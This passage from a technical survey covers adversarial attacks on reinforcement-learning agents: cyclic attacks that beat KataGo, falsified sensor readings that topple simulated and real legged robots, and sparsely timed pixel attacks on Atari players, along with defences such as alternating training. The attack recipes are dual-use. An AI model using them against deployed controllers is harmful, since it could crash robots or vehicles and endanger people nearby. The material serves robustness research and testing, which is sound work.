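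Gleave's expectation was partly right, because more search does help. An expert on the team picked ten positions where KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from games against an earlier attacker, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished attacker set deeper traps. In its wins against a 10-million-visit KataGo, KataGo made the decisive mistake 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games against a 1-million-visit KataGo, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

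The attacker learned concealment even though no term in the objective rewarded it. This happened because the curriculum kept increasing how far the victim looked ahead, so a shallow trap would no longer have worked.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, though top human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' moves.

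A person can adjust to a new opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then played the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Using the same plan, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

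These wins suggest that the other programs have much the same weakness and that the attacker's low win rates against them understated it. They also show that the attack doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones that only a computer could find. The access problem also matters less, since an attacker could learn on an open program and then use the strategy against a closed one.

The attacker is a poor player. In a month on the same server, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at about novice level. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo rather than as people, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped it much.

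### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022 Wu began using hand-picked positions with a cyclic attack under way to start 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games. By May 2023 the original attacker won only about 6 per cent of games against the network alone and none of 50 at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

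In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two further defences. They trained attackers against the defended programs by the same method, usually starting from an existing attacker instead of random weights. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute, including that used to train any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the victim's.

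| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
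| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack works poorly when KataGo searches further.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the May version resisted them well. The older cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But a further 293 GPU-days of training produced an attacker that makes a larger, elongated ring and won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. That training used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

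The larger-ring attacker did better against the December version of KataGo than its predecessor had, winning 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits instead of 27 per cent. So the May version's higher loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo had got worse. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the predecessor had converged on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks himself. Against the December version at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 tries to win with the first cyclic attack in the table. With the larger ring, he won on his third try, at 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo barely searched. A person can still beat the hardened KataGo, but with more difficulty than the original.

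### Changing the network

The programs known to be vulnerable also all used convolutional networks, or probably did in the case of the closed programs. A convolutional network processes the board by combining neighbouring points layer by layer, which fits Wu's explanation. A *vision transformer* can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one in place of the convolutional network. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

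The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, and after further training won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. In one constructed position where Black was winning, the transformer gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning. When the researchers broke the ring by swapping a single stone, the estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent.

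Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. The result is weaker evidence that the attack needs little compute. This victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days, far less than the attacker's total of 2,632, and the additional training alone took 409.

A network that mixes the two designs may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained one on games between strong human players and tested it on 24 recorded games of the original attacker. The attack had a 24 per cent probability of success against it, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network trained on the same games. But hardened versions of KataGo also cope with the original attacker, and a test on its old games can't show how the mixed network would fare against a new attacker trained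 to beat it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the contest by training KataGo and the attacker in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the attacker again. After nine rounds KataGo was slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of games to the original version at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

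With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already faced, but it did not learn to handle rings in general. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and each new variation could beat a KataGo trained on the previous ones. These differences hardly matter to a human, because the same reply works against all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, much as Filan did with the robots.

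Across all nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' took 5,114. But KataGo could only train on attacks that somebody had already spent compute finding, and the final attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

Two other attackers, trained against the final KataGo without seeing the intermediate versions, won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. They stopped improving, which might mean that the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to exploit when it searches deeply, or that the training got stuck. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

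## Attackers that falsify the sensor readings of walking robots

The wrestlers and the Go program could affect a victim only by making moves in the same game. An attacker that controls the victim's sensors changes only the numbers that reach the victim's network, such as joint angles and velocities. The victim then chooses an action that would suit a slightly different situation from the one it is in.

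Sensors also make errors without any attacker. A car's GPS reading, for example, is always slightly wrong, though the error doesn't change the car's actual position. A trained attacker shows how much harm errors of a given size could do, so the method is useful even to engineers who don't expect anyone to hack their robot.

### A true state and a false one

The usual model is the *state-adversarial MDP*, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It adds one item to an ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$. Most experiments use

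$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every reading } i\}$$

so the attacker can make every reading wrong at the same time, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The errors apply to normalised readings, which puts all the sensors on a common scale. A budget of 0.15 therefore means roughly 0.15 standard deviations of each reading.

At each step, the attacker sees $s$ and reports some $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$. The victim chooses its action $b$ from $\hat{s}$, but the physics continues from $s$. If the victim is fixed and has no memory, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false states:

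$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, b)$$

$$r_\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = -\sum_b \pi_v(b \mid \hat{s})\, r_v(s, b)$$

Here $r_v$ is the victim's reward. The sums resemble those for two players, except that the attacker now affects them only by changing the victim's action probabilities. Reports outside $B(s)$ earn a large negative constant, so the best attacker never makes them. Under mild conditions an MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state, so one attacker can minimise the victim's return wherever the episode starts.

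The victim's problem is harder than the attacker's. Against a fixed attacker, the victim faces a partially observable MDP because it never sees the true state, so its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. If the attacker can also adapt, an optimal policy without memory may not exist.

### A perfect policy led into traps

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a victim can be vulnerable to these attacks even if it doesn't use a neural network. The erratic way networks are known to react to small changes in their inputs therefore does not fully explain the attacks. The paper's example is a small grid with a target worth +1 and several traps worth −1. The victim looks up its actions in an exactly optimal table, so without an attacker it always reaches the target.

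The attacker may report any of the four cells next to the victim's true position. Suppose the victim is directly below a trap, and the table's action for the cell to the victim's left is "up". If the attacker reports that cell, the victim goes up and hits the trap. Zhang and colleagues solved the attacker's MDP for their grid. The resulting attacker repeatedly drives the victim into a trap, so the victim's undiscounted total reward falls without limit.

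Memory helps here, but smoothing the network cannot, because there is no network. Zhang and colleagues gave the grid and this attacker to a program that solves partially observable MDPs, and it found a controller with eight internal memory states that collects almost the full reward. That controller was computed for one known attacker, though, so a new attacker might still beat it.

### Training the attacker

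A walking robot has too many states for an exact solution, so Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO instead. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, later named the method SA-RL. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and samples a change $\Delta$, with one number for each sensor reading.
2. The program clips $s + \Delta$ so that no reading is off by more than $\varepsilon$.
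3. The frozen victim receives the clipped state $\hat{s}$ and acts.
4. The simulator moves the robot from its true state and returns the victim's reward $r$.
5. The program stores $s$, $\Delta$, the next state and the attacker's reward, which is $-r$.

PPO updates the attacker after each batch of these steps. Clipping enforces the budget exactly, so the objective needs no penalty term. The budget doesn't limit how often the attacker acts, so SA-RL falsifies the readings at every step, whereas some other attackers do so only at selected steps.

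SA-RL does not use the victim's weights or gradients, but it assumes the attacker can read the true state without error, change every sensor reading without delay, and learn from the victim's reward at each step. These assumptions are reasonable for a developer testing a robot in simulation, but a real intruder would struggle to meet them.

### Four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on four simulated robots in MuJoCo: Hopper, which has one leg; Walker2d, which has two; HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner; and Ant, which has four legs. The victims had been trained with ordinary PPO to move forwards. They compared SA-RL with five other attacks, three of which appear below. Random noise uses no information about the victim. *Maximal action difference* searches for the false reading that changes the victim's action most. *Robust Sarsa*, the strongest of the five against these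 victims, first learns to estimate the long-term value of the victim's actions, then searches for a false reading that leads the victim to choose an action with a low estimated value.

| Robot | Readings | Budget $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
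| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The numbers are the victim's average return over 50 episodes. Ant keeps more than 90 per cent of its return under random noise, so errors of this size do little damage unless the attacker chooses them well. Under Robust Sarsa, Ant and HalfCheetah nearly stop moving. Under SA-RL they run backwards, so their returns are negative.

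The maximal action difference attack treats each step separately, but the largest change to the current action may not do the most harm later. SA-RL learns from whole episodes, so it can do slightly less damage now to get the robot into a worse position. SA-RL improves only modestly on Robust Sarsa for Hopper and Walker2d. Their episodes end when the robot falls, which probably leaves the attacker little time to make it walk the wrong way.

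The comparison also reflects how many settings were tried for each method. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 SA-RL attackers for each victim, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the most damaging one. For Robust Sarsa they tried 30 settings. Taking the best of many attackers is the right way to estimate a worst case, but a less fair way to compare two methods.

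Even with this advantage, SA-RL did less damage than Robust Sarsa to five of the 28 victims in the full results. Most of the 28 had been trained to resist attacks or had memory. The lemma guarantees that an optimal attacker exists, but not that PPO will find it.

### Choosing a direction for the action

The SA-RL attacker outputs one number for every sensor reading, or 111 numbers per step for Ant. If the victim sees images, the attacker must output a change to every pixel. Many of these outputs have the same effect, because false readings matter only through the action they cause, and Ant's action has only eight numbers.

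PA-AD, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses this fact to divide the attack into two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and decides how the victim's action should change. An *actor*, which does no learning, then finds a false reading that produces the change. For a robot with continuous actions, the director names a target action $\hat{a}$ and the actor looks for

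$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s' \in B(s)} \left\| \pi_v(s') - \hat{a} \right\|$$

where $\pi_v(s')$ is the action the victim takes on reading $s'$. The actor solves this approximately by following gradients through the victim's network. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward, as in SA-RL.

When the victim chooses at random among a few discrete actions, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the victim's action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attacker always makes the largest shift allowed in some direction, so an optimal attack doesn't require the director to learn how far to shift the probabilities. The proof assumes a finite MDP and an actor that solves its problem exactly.

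PA-AD's drawback is that it requires white-box access, since its actor needs the victim's weights to compute gradients. Sun and colleagues accept this because they see PA-AD mainly as a tool for developers, who have the weights of their own systems.

With the same victims and budgets as before, PA-AD reduced Ant's return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL. It reduced Hopper's return to 160 and Walker2d's to 804. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. PA-AD's advantage is largest on Ant, where its director has to choose far fewer numbers than SA-RL does.

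The difference was much larger in Atari games, where the victims' input is the screen image. In Pong, a well-trained victim wins by 21 points. SA-RL barely affected it, while PA-AD made it lose by 21 with a budget of 0.0002 on pixel values between 0 and 1. In RoadRunner, PA-AD cut the average score from 46,278 to 0. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so the results show that SA-RL learns slowly from images but don't rule out that it could succeed with more training.

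The Pong budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level in a 256-level image. Rounding the image to whole levels would erase a change that small, so an attacker couldn't produce it by altering the scene in front of a camera. It would have to alter the numbers inside the software, just before they reach the network.

### How inconspicuous is a small error?

Researchers usually justify the budget by saying that small errors are hard to notice. This is plausible for a single reading at a single moment, but the budget limits each reading separately, so the combined error can be much larger. If all 111 of Ant's readings are off by 0.15, the false state is $0.15\sqrt{111} \approx 1.6$ away from the true one in Euclidean distance.

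The budget also does not require readings to be consistent over time. An attacker may report a joint angle that is too high by $\varepsilon$ at one step and too low by $\varepsilon$ at the next. The joint then appears to jump by $2\varepsilon$, and the velocity reading need not match that jump. The sequence breaks the laws of motion even though each reading is within the budget.

A victim can check whether its sensor readings have been falsified. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on episodes without attacks and set it to raise a false alarm 3 per cent of the time. It caught SA-RL-style attacks in four simple control tasks nearly every time. The attacker's budget, here a limit on the Euclidean size of the whole error, was 0.2. Ten people who watched short videos of two of the tasks, a balancing pole and a pendulum, also recognised most of the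 attacked episodes as suspicious. The human study was very small, but the detector's result shows that an attack can be easy to detect even when the error at each step is small.

For image inputs, a perturbation budget can be too loose or too strict. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a driving scene with plainly visible noise in which the pedestrians have not moved.

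Hiding the false readings doesn't hide their effect, either. Anyone standing beside an Ant that runs backwards can see that something is wrong.

### A real four-legged robot

An attacker's error budget would be more meaningful if it were based on the errors that real sensors make. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, took this approach with ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The victim was a walking controller that had helped a team win DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. On flat indoor ground, the robot's estimate of its own orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, so they allowed the attacker errors of up to 3 degrees. They also limited how fast the errors could change, so that a swing from −3 to +3 degrees took at least 0.4 seconds.

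The attacker could falsify the robot's orientation readings, send steering commands of up to half a metre per second, or push the feet with up to 15 newtons. In simulation, any two of these together made the robot fall, but none did alone. False orientation readings and steering commands together also toppled the real robot, although the team stopped each test before the robot hit the ground. When the team scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

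Shi and colleagues first rewarded the attacker with the negative of the victim's reward, as SA-RL does, but it failed to make the robot fall. The victim's reward includes penalties for things like walking at the wrong speed or using too much torque. These penalties stop when the robot falls, so the attacker did better by keeping it upright and walking badly. Shi and colleagues then replaced this reward with one that penalised the attacker for every step the robot stayed upright and gave small bonuses for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints.

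They also added a regularisation term. Without it, the attacker flipped between the largest positive and negative errors, as a *bang-bang* controller does, whereas real orientation errors drift. The penalty is

$$\lambda \prod_i \left\| \theta_i \right\|_\infty$$

where $\theta_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$ of the attacker's network. The product is an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes, so penalising it makes the errors smoother. The size limit stays the same. This gets closer to realistic sensor error than a radius alone, though a smooth sequence may still be one that a real sensor would almost never produce.

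Ordinary tests would probably have missed weaknesses of this kind. On a simpler simulated controller, Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and the robot survived all 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same force limit toppled it every time. The researchers then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to push and steer the robot with joysticks for five minutes each. Three made it fall, and their average times ranged from 4 to 11.5 seconds. An attacker restricted to similar information and reaction speed needed 1.4 seconds.

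The team repaired the competition controller by training it further in simulation, with the learned attacker present 5 per cent of the time. New attackers could not topple the repaired version even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as well as before. The new attackers may have failed only because they were not trained well enough, but the real robot also kept its footing better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress.

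### Training the victim and attacker in turn

The main defence in the simulated benchmarks is *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with their attack. PPO updates the victim on one batch of data while the attacker stays fixed, then updates the attacker while the victim stays fixed. Training in the Go experiments alternated in a similar way, but each side trained for much longer before the switch.

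Zhang and colleagues' best version also gives the victim a network with memory, as the gridworld suggests, and adds a penalty to the victim's objective when its action changes too much within $B(s)$. They call training with the penalty alone SA-PPO. On Ant, the penalty seems to account for most of the improvement. The worst return under any of their attacks was −513 for a victim with memory but no special training, 716 with memory and alternating training, and 3,765 with all three.

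Sun and colleagues then attacked the same defended victims with PA-AD, which revealed how much these tests had missed. They also trained new victims against PA-AD, a training variant they call PA-ATLA.

| Robot | Victim's training | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA, best version | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
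| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA, best version | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |

The Ant that kept 3,765 points under SA-RL kept only 220 under PA-AD with the same budget, so it had seemed robust partly because the SA-RL attacker was weak. The PA-ATLA victims score much higher in the PA-AD column, but that column tests them with the kind of attacker they trained against. On Hopper, a PA-ATLA victim scored 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL, so a defence needs testing with several kinds of attacker.

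### Attacks that leave the task solvable

In alternating training, it is hard to choose how strong to make the attacker. The victim learns little if the attacker is too weak, but if it is too strong, no policy can do the task and the victim has no useful reward to learn from. An attack with a fixed radius can be too weak at one point in an episode and too strong at another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot could lose almost all its sensor information in an open field and recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the robot trains.

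Their *reward-preserving attacks* limit the harm instead of the size of the error. For each state and action, let $Q$ be the best return possible without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best return possible against the strongest allowed attack. An attack is acceptable if the best return against it, $Q_{\text{attack}}$, satisfies

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

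for a chosen fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires an attack that leaves at least 68 within reach. The condition concerns a victim that has adapted to the attack, so the present victim may score far less.

Nobody can compute these best returns for a simulated robot, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the victim and train a second network to predict its return under errors of different sizes. At each step, the program checks 40 candidate sizes and picks the largest that the predictions allow. It then draws the actual size at random around that value, so that the second network also learns from weaker and stronger attacks. A standard gradient method chooses the direction of the error, so reinforcement learning controls only its size.

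They tested the method on HalfCheetah, first with a frozen victim. Lower values of $\alpha$ produced larger errors and lower returns, as intended. They then trained the victim against the attacks for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Victims trained with one fixed error size handled that size but did poorly against much smaller or larger errors. Training with random sizes helped, but the victim trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ scored higher at every error size tested, and also without an attack.

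The evidence comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting, and covers only false observations. The main tests also use the same gradient method that generated the training attacks. The PA-AD results for Ant are a reason for caution about these tests, because a victim can look robust until someone trains a better attacker against it.

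## Choosing when to attack in Atari games

SA-RL and PA-AD falsify the victim's observations at every step, even when a wrong action would do no harm. In the Atari game Pong, the victim moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to get back, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a point. An attacker that can recognise these moments can attack much less often.

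Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this idea into the *strategically-timed attack*. Their attacker alters the screen images that reach the victim's network, and a switch $x_t$ determines whether it does so at step $t$. Over an episode of $L$ steps, the ideal attacker would solve

$$\min_{x,\,\delta}\; R(s_1 + x_1\delta_1,\, \dots,\, s_L + x_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma$$

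where $R$ is the victim's expected return, $\delta_t$ is the change to the image, and $\Gamma$ is the number of steps the attacker may alter, which is much smaller than $L$.

This problem is very hard to solve exactly. There are about 8 trillion ways to place five attacks in 1,000 steps, even before the attacker decides how to change each image. The attacker also can't evaluate the steps separately, because an attack at step 10 affects everything the victim sees afterwards.

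### Attacking when the victim is confident

Lin and colleagues therefore use a simple rule. At each step, the attacker computes the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s) = \max_b \pi_v(b \mid s) - \min_b \pi_v(b \mid s)$$

and attacks if the gap is at least a threshold $\beta$. If a well-trained victim gives every action about the same probability, its choice probably doesn't matter. If it strongly prefers one action, a different one is likely to be costly. For a victim trained by deep Q-learning, the attacker first converts the estimated action values into probabilities.

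When the rule triggers an attack, an optimiser searches for a small change to the image that makes the victim choose its least preferred action. The optimiser uses the victim's weights and keeps the change to each pixel below about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under two brightness levels out of 256.

In the Pong game that Lin and colleagues illustrate, the ball is far from the paddle at step 25 and the victim has only a weak preference between actions. Altering the image at that step does not affect the score. At step 84 the victim strongly prefers to move up, and a small change to the image makes it move down and miss the ball.

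Lin and colleagues tested the rule in Pong and four other Atari games, on victims trained by deep Q-learning and by A3C. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps reduced the victim's score as much as attacking all of them. In most of the games, though not in Pong, the victims trained by deep Q-learning were easier to attack than those trained by A3C, which usually plays Atari better. The researchers suggest that stronger players may also be more robust, but later results for Space Invaders don't fit this pattern.

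The rule involves no learning. Its threshold affects the number of attacks only indirectly, so the attacker may not stay within $\Gamma$. The rule also requires discrete actions to compare, so it doesn't work for a robot controlled by continuous joint forces. Most importantly, it uses only the current step, with the victim's confidence as a proxy for how much damage a mistake would do.

### Predicting the damage

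Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the victim's confidence can be a poor guide to when to attack. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the threshold rule tended to attack on a straight stretch of road, where the victim had strong preferences because it was earning a lot of reward. A brief steering error did little harm there, and the car was much easier to crash near a corner.

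Their *critical point attack* predicts the damage instead. The attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it uses this network to compare what would normally happen with what would happen if it forced the victim to take other actions over the next $N$ steps. It attacks if some sequence of forced actions would change a measure of danger by more than a threshold. For the car, the measure is the distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tries 200 steering angles for a single step and looks three steps ahead, since a steering error takes a moment to have an effect.

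This method requires a person to define danger for each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also built the *antagonist attack*, which needs no such definition because it learns when to attack through reinforcement learning. The attacker's network outputs a number $p$ and a target action $a'$. If $p$ is above 0.5, the program alters the image to make the victim take $a'$. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. A counter limits the attacker to $N$ attacks.

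The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to reduce the victim's return substantially.

| Task | Threshold rule | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | About 80 | 1 | Not tested |

On simulated robots, the antagonist needed one step for Hopper, two for a balancing pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah.

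The improvement in Atari is smaller than the paper's introduction implies. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare attacking two steps with the 25 per cent of steps reported by Lin and colleagues, but in their own tests the threshold rule needed only five or six steps. These counts also seem to cover a single rally or life. Six steps were 9 per cent of the total in Pong, which implies an episode of about 67 steps, while a full game lasts until one player has 21 points. The advantage in TORCS, where the attack needed one step instead of about 80, is much more convincing.

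### Learning when to switch the attack on

Suppose the attacker can force any action it wants by altering the image. Let $n$ be the number of attacks it has left. Choosing the moments then becomes an ordinary MDP with state $(s, n)$:

$$P_\alpha(s',\, n - x \mid s, n, x, a') = x\, P(s' \mid s, a') + (1 - x) \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b)$$

with $x = 0$ whenever $n = 0$. The best attacker acts only if an attack now is worth more than saving it for later. That depends on $n$, since an attacker with one attempt left should be pickier than one with five. The antagonist of Sun, Zhang and colleagues sees only $s$, so it can't take this into account.

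*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds $n$ and the victim's next action to what the attacker observes. The victims are driving policies that must turn left across oncoming traffic in a simulator. Both the number of attacks and the size of each change are limited. With about three attacks per episode, the attacker caused a collision more than 90 per cent of the time in most settings. Its reward encourages safety violations, because reducing the victim's reward may cause nothing worse than harsh braking. Shi and colleagues similarly had to change their attacker's reward because the attacker made a robot walk badly instead of fall.

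Under a strict limit, an attacker that uses its three attempts early keeps producing decisions that have no effect, and these fill the training data. Fan and colleagues end the episode once the attempts run out, which they call trajectory clipping. As written, their algorithm resets the simulator right after the last attack, so a crash a few steps later would earn the attacker no reward. This could bias the attacker towards attacks that work immediately. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) keeps the same kind of step limit and uses prior knowledge from an expert to make training more efficient.

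Mo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy*, had already combined clipping with padding of the recorded episodes. Their attacker learns separately when to intervene and which action to induce. It then takes a ready-made change from a database instead of computing one during the game. Fan and colleagues point out that such a database is hard to build when the victim's actions are continuous and its observations are complex.

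The attacker can also learn only the timing. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy to choose which frames to attack in continuous control tasks, while a fixed adversary supplies the changes. The paper reports more damage than when the attack runs at every step. Some of the fixed adversary's changes must have helped the victim, so skipping them made the attack stronger. An ideal attacker with no limit on how often it attacks would not benefit from a separate timing policy, because it could already leave any frame unchanged.

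Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning Key Steps to Attack Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also replaced hand-written timing rules for Atari with reinforcement learning, and found that the learned steps were more effective under a budget. In some simulated robot tasks, attacking only at isolated key moments can do too little damage, because a robot may recover from one bad action but not from several in a row. *Understanding minimal time attacks on reinforcement learning agents* describes such situations and proposes a short run of consecutive attacks instead.

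Research on StarCraft teams, covered in the next section, proves by example that threshold rules can be suboptimal. Its method penalises the attacker for each attacked step.

### Critical states for an opponent in the game

Timing also matters to an attacker that can't alter observations. Jiang and colleagues built a two-part method for opponents in a shared environment. In the first part, one language model writes several candidate reward functions, and the method briefly trains an attacker with each. A second language model compares the results and picks the best candidate, which the first model then tries to improve.

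The second part looks for *critical states*, where a mistake by the victim would greatly reduce its return. An additional policy learns when to replace the victim's action with a random one. It is trained to minimise the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements between a lower and an upper limit. Adjustable multipliers enforce both limits approximately.

The attacker then trains further, with a bonus only in the states the switch selected. The bonus is higher when the attacker's move has a large effect on the victim's next action but a small effect on the victim's next observation. This encourages the attacker to look for small movements that cause the victim to make large errors.

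The finished attacker still moves at every step, however, so this is not a sparse attack. The critical states only direct its training. Finding them requires replacing the victim's actions, which the attacker isn't allowed to do in the contest, so that part of the training would need a simulator with a copy of the victim.

### Changing one pixel

An attack can also be sparse within each image. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed between one and ten pixels in 84-by-84 images. They tested the attack on six Atari games, with victims trained by four algorithms. The attacker had access to the victim's action probabilities but not its weights.

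For each attacked frame, a genetic algorithm tries up to 400 combinations of pixel positions and brightness values. It keeps the better candidates, combines them and alters them randomly. Each candidate's score is the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the victim's original action. A positive score means that a different action is now more probable than the original, so the search can stop. Starting from the pixel that worked in the previous attacked frame often made the search much faster, and sometimes that pixel worked again without any search.

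A separate rule limits attacks to frames where the *entropy* of the victim's action probabilities is below a threshold. Entropy is low when the victim is confident. The idea is the same as in Lin and colleagues' rule, but entropy accounts for every action instead of only the most and least likely.

Changing four pixels or fewer ruined most victims' scores in most games. In Breakout, where the victim uses a paddle to keep a ball in play, changing a single pixel cut all four victims' scores by more than half. When Qu and colleagues also restricted the frames, the score of the victim trained by deep Q-learning fell from 224 to 13.7 after attacks on an average of six frames out of 535. Under the same settings, the victim trained with PPO also lost much of its score, but the attacker altered 27 frames.

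In Space Invaders, one victim scored higher than the deep Q-learning victim when neither was attacked, but its score fell faster as the number of changed pixels grew. Playing well without an attack therefore does not guarantee robustness.

Qu and colleagues do not use reinforcement learning to choose the pixels. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) does, but it attacks image classifiers, which make one decision per image. The method starts from an image that already fools the classifier and learns how many altered values to try restoring at once. With 1 per cent of the values altered, it made the classifier give a chosen wrong label for 61 per cent of images in a standard test set, compared with 25 per cent for an earlier method.

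### Rare attacks can still be visible
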